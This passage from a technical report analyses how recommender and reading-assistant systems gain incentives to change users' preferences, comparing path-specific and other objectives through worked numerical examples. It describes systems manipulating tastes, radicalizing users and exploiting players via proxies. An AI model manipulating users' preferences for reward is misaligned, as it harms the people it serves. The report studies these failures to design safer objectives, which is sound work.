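An invented example, adapted from the pair of models in Avin and colleagues' proof, shows what is missing. An assistant can send a short article (the default) or a long one. A reader who finishes either article learns enough to follow a sequel and acquires a taste for the subject. The sequel earns 6 if the reader has both the knowledge and the taste, and nothing otherwise. The long article also earns 3 immediately, whether or not the reader finishes it.

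The designer protects taste, so the long article's score must combine the knowledge a reader gets from the long article with the taste they would have got from the short one. The sequel is then worth 6 times the share of readers who would finish whichever article they received. In a trial, two thirds of readers finish the short article and one third finish the long one. Two quite different populations, each with three equally common types of reader, could produce this result.

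| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| One third of readers | Would finish only the long article | Would finish either |
| Another third | Would finish only the short article | Would finish only the short article |
| The remaining third | Would finish only the short article | Would finish neither |
| Score of the long article | 3 + 0 = **3** | 3 + 2 = **5** |
| Score of the short article | **4** | **4** |

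The assistant should send the short article to population A and the long one to population B, but no trial that sends each reader only one article can distinguish the two populations. Sending both articles to the same reader doesn't help either, because the first article changes the reader.

The problem comes from the way knowledge and taste combine. If each added 3 to the sequel's value separately, the sequel would be worth 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 3 in both populations, and the trial would be enough. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception, where experiments can determine the effect despite a recanting witness.

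A designer can also add an assumption. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) distinguishes trials that someone could run from assumptions about how the same person would respond in two different worlds. No trial can measure how common a given pair of responses is, but a researcher may have good grounds for assuming that it never occurs. Here one might assume that anyone who would finish the long article would also finish the short one. This rules out population A, and the long article scores 5. If one instead assumes that finishing one article is unrelated to finishing the other, two ninths of readers would finish whichever article they were given, and the long article scores about 4.3. Without any assumption, the trial shows only that the score is between 3 and 5. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues warn in *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) that some causal assumptions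 can't be tested with any data.

Better experiments may help in some cases. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates questions about causal routes so that future randomized trials can test them, but its answers can differ from those of the nested counterfactuals used here when there is a recanting witness. According to *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), an experimenter would have to control an interface through which one mechanism receives its information about the action. An engineer can do this with software, for example by giving a click predictor a false record of which article a user read, but nobody can give false information to whatever forms a reader's tastes without also changing what the reader knows.

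In a simulator, however, the calculation is easy. The designer knows every equation, so they can run the same simulated reader twice with the same random numbers, once with each article, and copy the taste from one run into the other. But the answer is only as accurate as the equations, and the trial can't show which equations are right, because simulators of population A and population B would fit it equally well.

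Language models now allow much richer simulations, but these have the same limitation. *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 simulated film viewers only action and horror films. When asked to rate 500 random films, they tended to give those two genres higher ratings, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This matches a known effect of exposure on people, but the paper says the result needs further validation.

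Farquhar and colleagues reply that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive to control the delicate state, as long as the substituted value doesn't depend on the action. In the example, a designer who guesses wrong about the population sends the wrong article, but the assistant still gains nothing from changing anyone's taste. This defence works if the designer has identified taste correctly and kept it out of everything else the score uses.

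### Learning from records how tastes change

A designer may not have to write the equations by hand. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues test the forecasting method described earlier, which trains a model on records of past use. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network also used in language models, on 7,500 simulated interactions of ten steps each and tested it on another 2,500.

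Preferences in this simulation are directions on a circle, and users start close together, around 130 degrees. At each step, users move towards preferences they expect the recommender to satisfy, while also weighing what they like now. Near two points on the circle, users choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting their preferences there. The researchers set up the simulation this way so that a long-horizon system would gain from manipulating users.

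The researchers rated each recommender's results by the preferences users had at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The penalized recommenders trained on the sum of all three ratings, and the others trained only on the rating by current preferences. The table gives the results when the researchers used the true equations for both training and evaluation.

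| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so that they liked what it showed. Under their original preferences, users would have rated those items slightly below zero. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and prevented most of the shift, but it didn't remove the preference path. The sum still includes engagement under the changed preferences, and the other two ratings apply to items that the changed users chose.

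A real designer wouldn't know the true equations, so the researchers repeated the test with the learned model. A penalized long-horizon recommender trained entirely inside the learned model reached a true sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized one. The learned model also ranked the recommenders in the right order.

But the learned model greatly understated how far the unpenalized recommenders moved people. Carroll and colleagues measure the distance from natural preferences by subtracting the third rating from the first. For the long-horizon recommender in the table, the true distance is 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58, and the model's estimate of 3.53 is 59% too low. For the unpenalized recommender trained inside the model, the true distance is 8.23, and the estimate of 5.01 is 39% too low. For the penalized recommenders, the model overstated the distance. A designer could use such a model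 to choose the safer of two recommenders, but might wrongly approve a manipulative one because its estimated shift was below some limit.

The choice rule that the method assumes is another weakness. In the simulation, the chance that a user picks an item grows exponentially with β times how much they like it, so choices are less random when β is higher. With two items on offer, a user with β = 1 who likes one of them more by 1 picks it 73% of the time, and so does a user with β = 4 who likes it more by only 0.25. Records of their choices therefore can't distinguish the two users. More generally, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different beliefs about a user's preferences can predict exactly the same choices. This caused little trouble in their tests, where they had restricted the form of the preferences. The estimates also remained fairly accurate when they gave the model a somewhat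 wrong choice rule.

A related method is meant for users whose preferences an earlier recommender has already changed. One network infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and another simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The method has the same difficulty with choice rules, and nobody can check the simulated preferences against real ones, because these users never had the other recommender.

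### What studies of real users can measure

Random assignment can show how much an assistant changes people's stated preferences overall, as it did for Shi and colleagues, but the questions need care. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed participants for three weeks. One of its analyses had to leave out the baseline measure of how people compared AI with human company, because the baseline question asked about chatbots in general while the weekly questions asked about the participant's own chatbot.

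Companies have far more data from ordinary use, but their records often lack the information needed for a model like Carroll and colleagues'. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) audited the logs of a personalized news service. The logs held users' current preference profiles but no dated record of how the profiles had changed. Of 11,440 clicks on days with a recorded list of recommendations, only 11.29% were on articles from that day's list. For the other clicks, the list doesn't show which articles the user was choosing between.

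A platform's estimate of a user's taste can also change when the taste itself hasn't. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment with celebrity videos, distinguishes a user's taste from the platform's learned representation of it. The paper predicts that the platform will learn most from an intervention about users whose interest in celebrities it has detected but not yet estimated well. If these users then see and watch more celebrity videos, a model trained on the logs could attribute the increase to a change in their taste when it came from the platform's learning.

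None of these studies predicts how real people's tastes would change under a new recommender and compares the prediction with their true tastes, as Carroll and colleagues did with simulated people. Researchers can check predictions of what real people will choose or say, but they have no record of the true tastes behind those choices.

### What a missed change is worth

Mistakes about taste matter most when the missed part of a change can still raise the score. In the reading assistant example, the Hook earns 2 apart from its effect on taste and another 8 through that effect. Suppose the designer's model attributes a share u of this effect to something the objective still counts, such as knowledge or habit. The Hook then beats the Lesson, which scores 5, if

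$$2 + 8u > 5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad u > \tfrac{3}{8}$$

The assistant will not choose the Hook as long as the designer misses at most 37.5% of the change. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the learned model missed 39% and 59% of the distance that the unpenalized recommenders had moved people's preferences. That was a different setting, but errors of that size would lead the assistant to choose the Hook here.

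A decision about the boundary can have the same result as a measurement error. If five of the Hook's eight points came through a habit, and the designer chose to leave habits unprotected, u would be 5/8 and the Hook would score 7.

Stronger influence leaves less room for error. If the changed user rated day 2 at 100 instead of 10, the effect through taste would be 98, and the Hook would win once the designer missed just over 3% of it. A longer horizon also reduces the margin. Suppose the changes last for D days after day 1, and each of those days is worth what day 2 was worth before. The Lesson then earns 1 + 4D and the Hook (2 + 8u)D, so the Hook wins if

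$$u > \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8D}$$

With one later day the limit is 3/8, as before. With ten it is about 26%, and it approaches 25% as the horizon grows.

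## Preference change that the system has no reason to cause

Even if a designer measured taste perfectly and kept all of the Hook's extra points out of the score, the assistant could still harm its user. The safety case for path-specific objectives has three premises:

1. The trained system acts only for reasons in its objective, which means that it does whatever the objective scores highest.
2. The objective contains no preference path.
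3. Only deliberate influence harms people's preferences.

If all three are true, the user's preferences are safe. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* treats a system's influence on something as "deliberate" if the system has an instrumental control incentive on that thing, so we can classify influence without looking inside the system.

The second premise depends on how well the designer can separate and measure preferences, as the last section discussed. The other two can fail even if the designer does both perfectly. A small addition to the reading assistant example shows how the third, the stability requirement, can fail.

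### An action that spoils the user's taste

Suppose the assistant has a fourth option for day 1, called Immersion. It fills the day with the user's favourite subject, which is tiring and earns 1. This prepares the user for an in-depth article on day 2, which they would rate at 5 if their taste hadn't changed. But by then the user is sick of the subject and rates the article at 0.

| Choice on day 1 | Day 1 | Day 2, by the original taste | Day 2, by the taste the user then has | Path-specific score | Ordinary long-term sum |
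|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Light | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Hook | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2 | **10** |
| Immersion | 1 | 5 | 0 | **6** | 1 |

The default is again Light reading, which doesn't change the user's taste, so the path-specific score uses the original taste for both days. The table omits the constant that the formal definition subtracts. The path-specific assistant chooses Immersion, and the user gets a total of 1. An ordinary long-term objective would rank Immersion last, but it would choose the Hook.

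The change in taste adds 8 points to the Hook and takes 5 from Immersion. Ignoring effects through taste removes both adjustments, so the assistant loses a reason to avoid Immersion as well as a reason to choose the Hook. It can overlook any amount of harm this way. If the changed user rated day 2 at −100, Immersion would still score 6.

Ignoring the changed user's ratings prevents the assistant from benefiting from the change, but the change can still harm the user. Immersion's 0 comes from a changed user, as the Hook's 10 does, so one could argue that neither should count and that Immersion gives the user the best second day by the original taste. But nobody has that taste on day 2, so nobody enjoys the article. The original user might also object to losing a favourite interest, which article ratings don't record.

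A comment by Holtman under *Counterfactual control incentives* describes a case where ignoring the path works well. A recommender plans five posts in a row, and the user either clicks through to the next one or leaves. The user clicks on a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it makes them like pandas so much that they click on every later panda post.

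Five panda posts bring 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97. A click-maximizing recommender therefore shows pandas. If the recommender instead calculates clicks as though the user's opinion of pandas stays the same, its estimate for the panda posts is only about 0.66, so it shows cats.

In the reverse case, the user clicks on a first panda post 60% of the time, but seeing one puts them off the site, so they never click again. Five panda posts then bring an average of only 0.6 clicks, and an ordinary recommender shows cat posts instead. A recommender that holds the user's opinions fixed calculates 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + 0.13 + 0.078 ≈ 1.38 clicks from panda posts, so it shows those and drives the user away.

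Farquhar and colleagues give a more serious example, in which the content a user would find most interesting under their present world-view might also radicalize them. A path-specific recommender would have no incentive to radicalize anyone, but it would show this content because it is interesting. The researchers call such effects incentivized side effects and leave them to future work.

### How stable are preferences?

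One counterexample is enough to show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues call proving stability an open challenge. Any state that can be manipulated is, by definition, unstable under some behaviour, so a claim of stability is about what a particular system is likely to do and is a matter of degree.

The risk from harmful actions depends on how they score as well as on how rare they are. Suppose one article in a hundred would radicalize the user, and the assistant always picks the article with the highest score. If radicalizing content scores no better than other content, the assistant picks the harmful article 1% of the time. If the quality that makes an article radicalizing also makes it the most interesting, and so the highest scoring, the assistant picks it every time.

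Small risks also accumulate. With a new set of a hundred articles each day and a 1% risk per choice, the chance of at least one harmful choice in a hundred days is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

This may be tolerable if the effects soon wear off, but not if a single article can change the user for good.

Farquhar and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that two kinds of state are stable. One is a state that designers can isolate, such as the program that implements a reward function. The other is a state that already withstands competing pressures, and their example is people's political preferences. A person who hears arguments from many sides may not be swayed much by a few articles that a recommender happens to show.

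That defence is plausible for small pushes in varying directions. It is weaker if the system's side effects all push the same way, or if the system supplies most of what a person reads, because then fewer other influences compete with it. The experiments described earlier, in which Gemini 3 Pro changed participants' views on public policy, don't settle whether the defence holds, because the model had instructions to persuade people.

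Tastes in reading or entertainment may be less stable than political views, since few people try to argue a friend out of a new favourite genre. In the simulated recommender described earlier, users' interests drifted even when a program picked articles at random, although the simulation assumed that people come to like whatever they see. A designer would need evidence about the specific preferences the system affects and the actions it tends to choose before relying on those preferences to stay stable.

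### A reason that comes back through a proxy

Earlier sections described two ways the first premise can fail. A training procedure can reward influence that the stated objective ignores, and a trained system may pursue a goal other than its reward. Armstrong and Gorman describe a third way, in which the system's learned model brings back the incentive that the designer removed.

One example comes from a patented method for selling items in mobile games. A system picks a new player's first opponent and is rewarded when the player then buys an expensive weapon. If the player loses to someone with a flashy, expensive weapon, they may conclude that the weapon was why they lost and buy one. To stop this, the designer instead rewards the system for the purchases it would expect if the player still ranked the weapons as they did at first.

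Suppose the system can choose an opponent with a plain sword or one with a flashy sword that is no better. Losing to either teaches the player that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy sword also changes how the player ranks the two. If the system restores the original ranking when it predicts what the player will buy, it predicts the cheaper sword either way, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

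Now replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Players learn to use whichever weapon they see, so their skill changes along with their ranking. With invented prices of 5 for the sword and 20 for the mace, two different models fit all the data:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's skill | Player's ranking | In the data? | Prediction from ranking | Prediction from skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
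| Sword | Sword | Original | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | Mace | Changed | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Mace | Mace | Original | No | 5 | 20 |

The designer's objective uses the last row, which never occurs. The correction works if the system has learned to predict purchases from the player's ranking. But if it has learned to predict them from skill, then skill has become a proxy for ranking, so restoring the original ranking makes no difference and the system keeps choosing opponents with maces. Armstrong and Gorman argue that this will generally happen to some extent when the protected variable and an unprotected one share information.

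In a comment under the post, the researchers who had defined the control incentive agreed that its absence doesn't protect a variable from side effects. Armstrong replied that the problem is more dangerous than side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. He has a point. The reader's spoiled taste has no effect on the assistant's score, whereas here the system looks for opponents who mislead players, because its model still predicts more money from them.

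The designer could collect more data by having some players practise with a mace without losing to one first, which would show what people with the skill and the original ranking buy. Without such an experiment, the few players who fit the last row may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are but buys the mace for its looks, and the system could end up choosing every player's opponent based on what this one artist bought.

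Holtman suggests holding the player's skill fixed too, and then any other variable that might act as a proxy. He notes that each added variable makes the system worse at choosing, and that a designer who fixes enough of them might as well pick opponents at random. Similarly, holding the user's knowledge fixed would remove the reason for the reading assistant to teach the Lesson.

### Two meanings of "incentive"

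Under the path-specific objective, immersion changes the user's taste, but the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on that taste. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces the term "impact incentive" for a system's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence raises the system's score or is a side effect. The assistant has an impact incentive on taste because the only optimal choice changes it.

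The June 2025 revision of Carey and colleagues' paper also covers impact incentives, which have a wider graphical criterion than control incentives. A system can change users' tastes as a side effect even when the diagram has no arrow from taste to the score, so a designer can't rule out side effects by deleting that arrow. As long as people's opinions respond to what they read, a recommender's diagram contains a path from posts to opinions, whatever the objective, and the designer has to find out how large the effect is.

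Carroll and colleagues also use "incentive" in a way that includes side effects, as part of the model introduced at the start, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set Θ of reward functions the person could have, the ratings $R_\theta$ that each one gives, and a transition rule:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\,\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\,\theta_t,\,a_t)$$

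The rule gives the probabilities of the next state and the next reward function, and both can depend on what the system does.

To say what counts as influence, Carroll and colleagues add an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's reward function may still change from step to step, and they call this its natural evolution. Write $\xi^\theta$ for a whole sequence of reward functions. A policy π influences the person if

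$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person in this sense.

They describe their definition as broader than those based on causal diagrams, and it does cover more side effects. Under it, the path-specific objective creates an incentive for influence if doing nothing would leave the user's taste unchanged, because the objective's optimal choice is Immersion. But the graphical definition covers some cases that theirs does not.

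The assistant in the earlier example withheld a cooking essay so that its user would go on liking cycling. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, the assistant has no incentive for influence, because the user's taste develops exactly as it would if the assistant did nothing. Under the graphical definition, however, keeping someone's preferences the same can be a form of control. The assistant has an instrumental control incentive because its score would fall from 6 to 3 if it showed the cycling article but the user acquired the taste for cooking anyway.

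The definitions differ because the two groups ask different questions. Researchers who use causal diagrams ask what the system would gain by changing people's preferences. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes an instrumental control incentive as covering what an agent is both able and willing to control. A designer can often rule out such an incentive from the diagram's arrows alone, without knowing how quickly people's tastes change or having a baseline for what would have happened without the system.

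Carroll and colleagues ask what happens to the person. A reader who has lost a favourite interest has the same complaint whether or not the assistant gained from the loss. Answering this question requires a full model of how preferences change and a definition of doing nothing, which may not be obvious. For a recommender, doing nothing might mean showing an unsorted list of articles, but when someone has just asked an assistant for advice, even silence can affect them. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should be especially careful about influence where inaction is hard to define.

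The same objective can therefore create an incentive in one sense but not the other. Carroll and colleagues accept that rating everything by a person's initial preferences removes what they call "direct" influence incentives, but they still count the influence that results.

### Eight ways to rate a changing person

Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective for their model has an equivalent in a standard Markov decision process if the state records the whole history. Optimizing an objective is therefore technically ordinary once it has been chosen. The difficulty is choosing it, and they compare eight candidates.

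The table applies each one to Bob over at least three steps. As before, Bob rates being left alone at 10 and conspiracy content at −100 when he has his ordinary preferences. Once converted, he rates the content at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system leaves a converted Bob alone for one step, his ordinary preferences return.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | If Bob starts with his ordinary preferences | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist | Main weakness |
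|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Converts him | Keeps him converted | Rewards influence that makes people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Converts him | Keeps him converted | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Leaves him alone | Keeps him converted | Locks in early preferences |
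| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would be at each step without the system | Leaves him alone | Shows one more video, then stops | Gives no credit for helping people to improve on their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person as they are, if the system causes no change | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person as they are, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Keeps him converted | Loses long-term benefits and can still reward influence |
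| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Requires a contested moral choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive of the eight objectives. If the system converts Bob, the converted Bob also rates the videos that converted him, so the system benefits from converting him even with a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people rate a response after reading it, when flattery may already have affected their judgement.

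The initial-reward objective can lead a system to change a person's later preferences as well as neglect them. If Bob has been converted and drifts back to his ordinary preferences by chance, the system converts him again because his starting preferences favour conspiracy content. The objective can also lead the system to push a person away from their starting preferences, as with Derek, the would-be poet in Parfit's example. The system keeps encouraging him even after he has become a poet and rates that life at −10 at every step.

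A path-specific objective protects Derek from this, but it does not protect against Immersion, which harms the user without being rewarded for the change in their preferences.

**Natural shifts reward.** This objective replaces the starting preferences with a forecast of how they would change under inaction:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\; R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

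A person who would have changed their mind anyway still benefits from the change, which reduces the risk of lock-in. A converted Bob receives one more video because his preferences at the first step are still the converted ones, but by the second step they are forecast to have returned to normal.

The objective doesn't help Derek either. Without the system he would still want to be a poet, so pushing him into it would score well under the preferences forecast for him. The reading assistant would still choose Immersion if the user's taste would otherwise have stayed the same. The objective also doesn't help someone who wants to change but wouldn't manage it alone. If a therapy patient would naturally stay in an unhealthy pattern of thought, the system evaluates everything it does for them by the preferences that go with that pattern.

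**Constrained real-time reward.** Here the system maximizes $U_{\text{RT}}$, the sum of the person's actual ratings, but only by policies that leave their preferences to develop as they would have without it:

$$\max_\pi\; E_\pi\big[U_{\text{RT}}\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) = P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Suppose the reading assistant's constraint applies only to taste, and inaction means Light reading. The constraint then rules out the Hook and Immersion, so the assistant chooses the Lesson, worth 5, over Light reading, worth 4. This is the first objective in this report that leads the assistant to the right choice among all four options.

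However, this depends on keeping knowledge out of θ. Carroll and colleagues define θ as anything about a person that affects their ratings, and the Lesson raises the rating of the later article by adding to the user's knowledge. Under their definition, the constraint would also rule out the Lesson, leaving only Light reading. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

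**ParetoUD.** The name combines two conditions. A policy is unambiguously desirable, or UD, if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy π when every step is rated by θ. The system must then choose a Pareto efficient UD policy, meaning that no other UD policy is better by one reward function and at least as good by all the others.

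Unlike the constraint, this rule allows influence that every version of the person approves of. Suppose a course of piano lessons has a total value of 2 to a beginner and 8 to the player they would become, while doing nothing has a value of 1 to both. The system may offer the lessons even though they change the person. It must do nothing in Bob's case, because with his ordinary preferences he rates conspiracy content far below inaction.

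The rule gives a veto to every self the system could create, including selves it never creates. For example, suppose the Hook would make the reader find lessons so dull that they would rate the Lesson plan at 1 and Light reading at 3. That version of the reader could block the Lesson, even though they would exist only if the assistant had used the Hook. Carroll and colleagues say the main drawback of ParetoUD is that it may allow no policy except inaction. They suggest that when this happens, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

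A ninth formula is unlikely to solve the problem, because the same ratings can describe both welcome and unwelcome influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Diana dislikes an AI trainer's nudges to work out while she is tired but welcomes them once she has energy. Most people would trust the energetic Diana more than the converted Bob, but her ratings are identical to his, so an objective that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike. It will handle at least one of them wrongly unless the designer adds a judgement about which kinds of change are acceptable.

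### What the repairs cost

One reply to the lock-in problem is to replan at every step using the person's current preferences. If Bob loses interest in conspiracies for some other reason, the system leaves him alone instead of converting him again. But as long as he remains a conspiracy theorist, he will keep asking for the videos, and the videos will keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues note that retraining a reward model from time to time has the same problem, because a person whose preferences the system has locked in may express those preferences again.

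Re-planning also comes too late to prevent Immersion. Suppose the user has five favourite subjects, and the assistant spends two days on each. It expects Immersion in the first subject to earn 6, so it chooses Immersion and spoils the user's interest in that subject. It then plans again with the user's new preferences and does the same with the next subject. After ten days the user has received 5 × 1 = 5, while a Lesson in each subject would have brought 25. The user's ratings of 0 don't correct the assistant, because the objective deliberately leaves out the effect that caused them.

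A designer could instead combine the path-specific objective with a penalty for changing the user's taste. In this example, the penalty can be smaller than under the ordinary long-term sum, where it had to exceed 5 to make the assistant prefer the Lesson to the Hook. The path-specific score already makes the Hook unattractive, so the penalty only has to exceed 6 − 5 = 1 to make the assistant prefer the Lesson to Immersion. But if the user's original taste would have rated Immersion's second day at 50, Immersion's path-specific score would be 51, and the penalty would have to exceed 46.

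The penalty also brings back the incentive to control the user's taste. Suppose the user takes up cooking after a meal at a friend's house, and the designer's forecast of natural change didn't include this. The assistant could reduce its penalty by steering the user back towards cycling. A strict constraint avoids the need to set the size of a penalty, but the system may end up doing very little. A looser constraint would allow more, but someone would have to decide how much change is acceptable and then measure it. In the simulation described in the last section, the learned model most underestimated the shifts caused by the recommenders that changed people's preferences the most.

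Another possible repair is to use the lower of the original and changed ratings for day 2, so that losses from a change in taste count but gains do not. The Lesson then scores 5, Light reading 4, the Hook 0 + 2 = 2 and Immersion 1 + 0 = 1, so the assistant chooses the Lesson. This works without a penalty or a ban on change, but it still requires estimating both ratings.

The problem arises when the user might welcome the change. In the cycling example, the article still scores 6, while the cooking essay scores at most 4, no matter how much the user comes to enjoy the recipes. The assistant therefore withholds the essay, as it would if it were planning to protect its current reward function.
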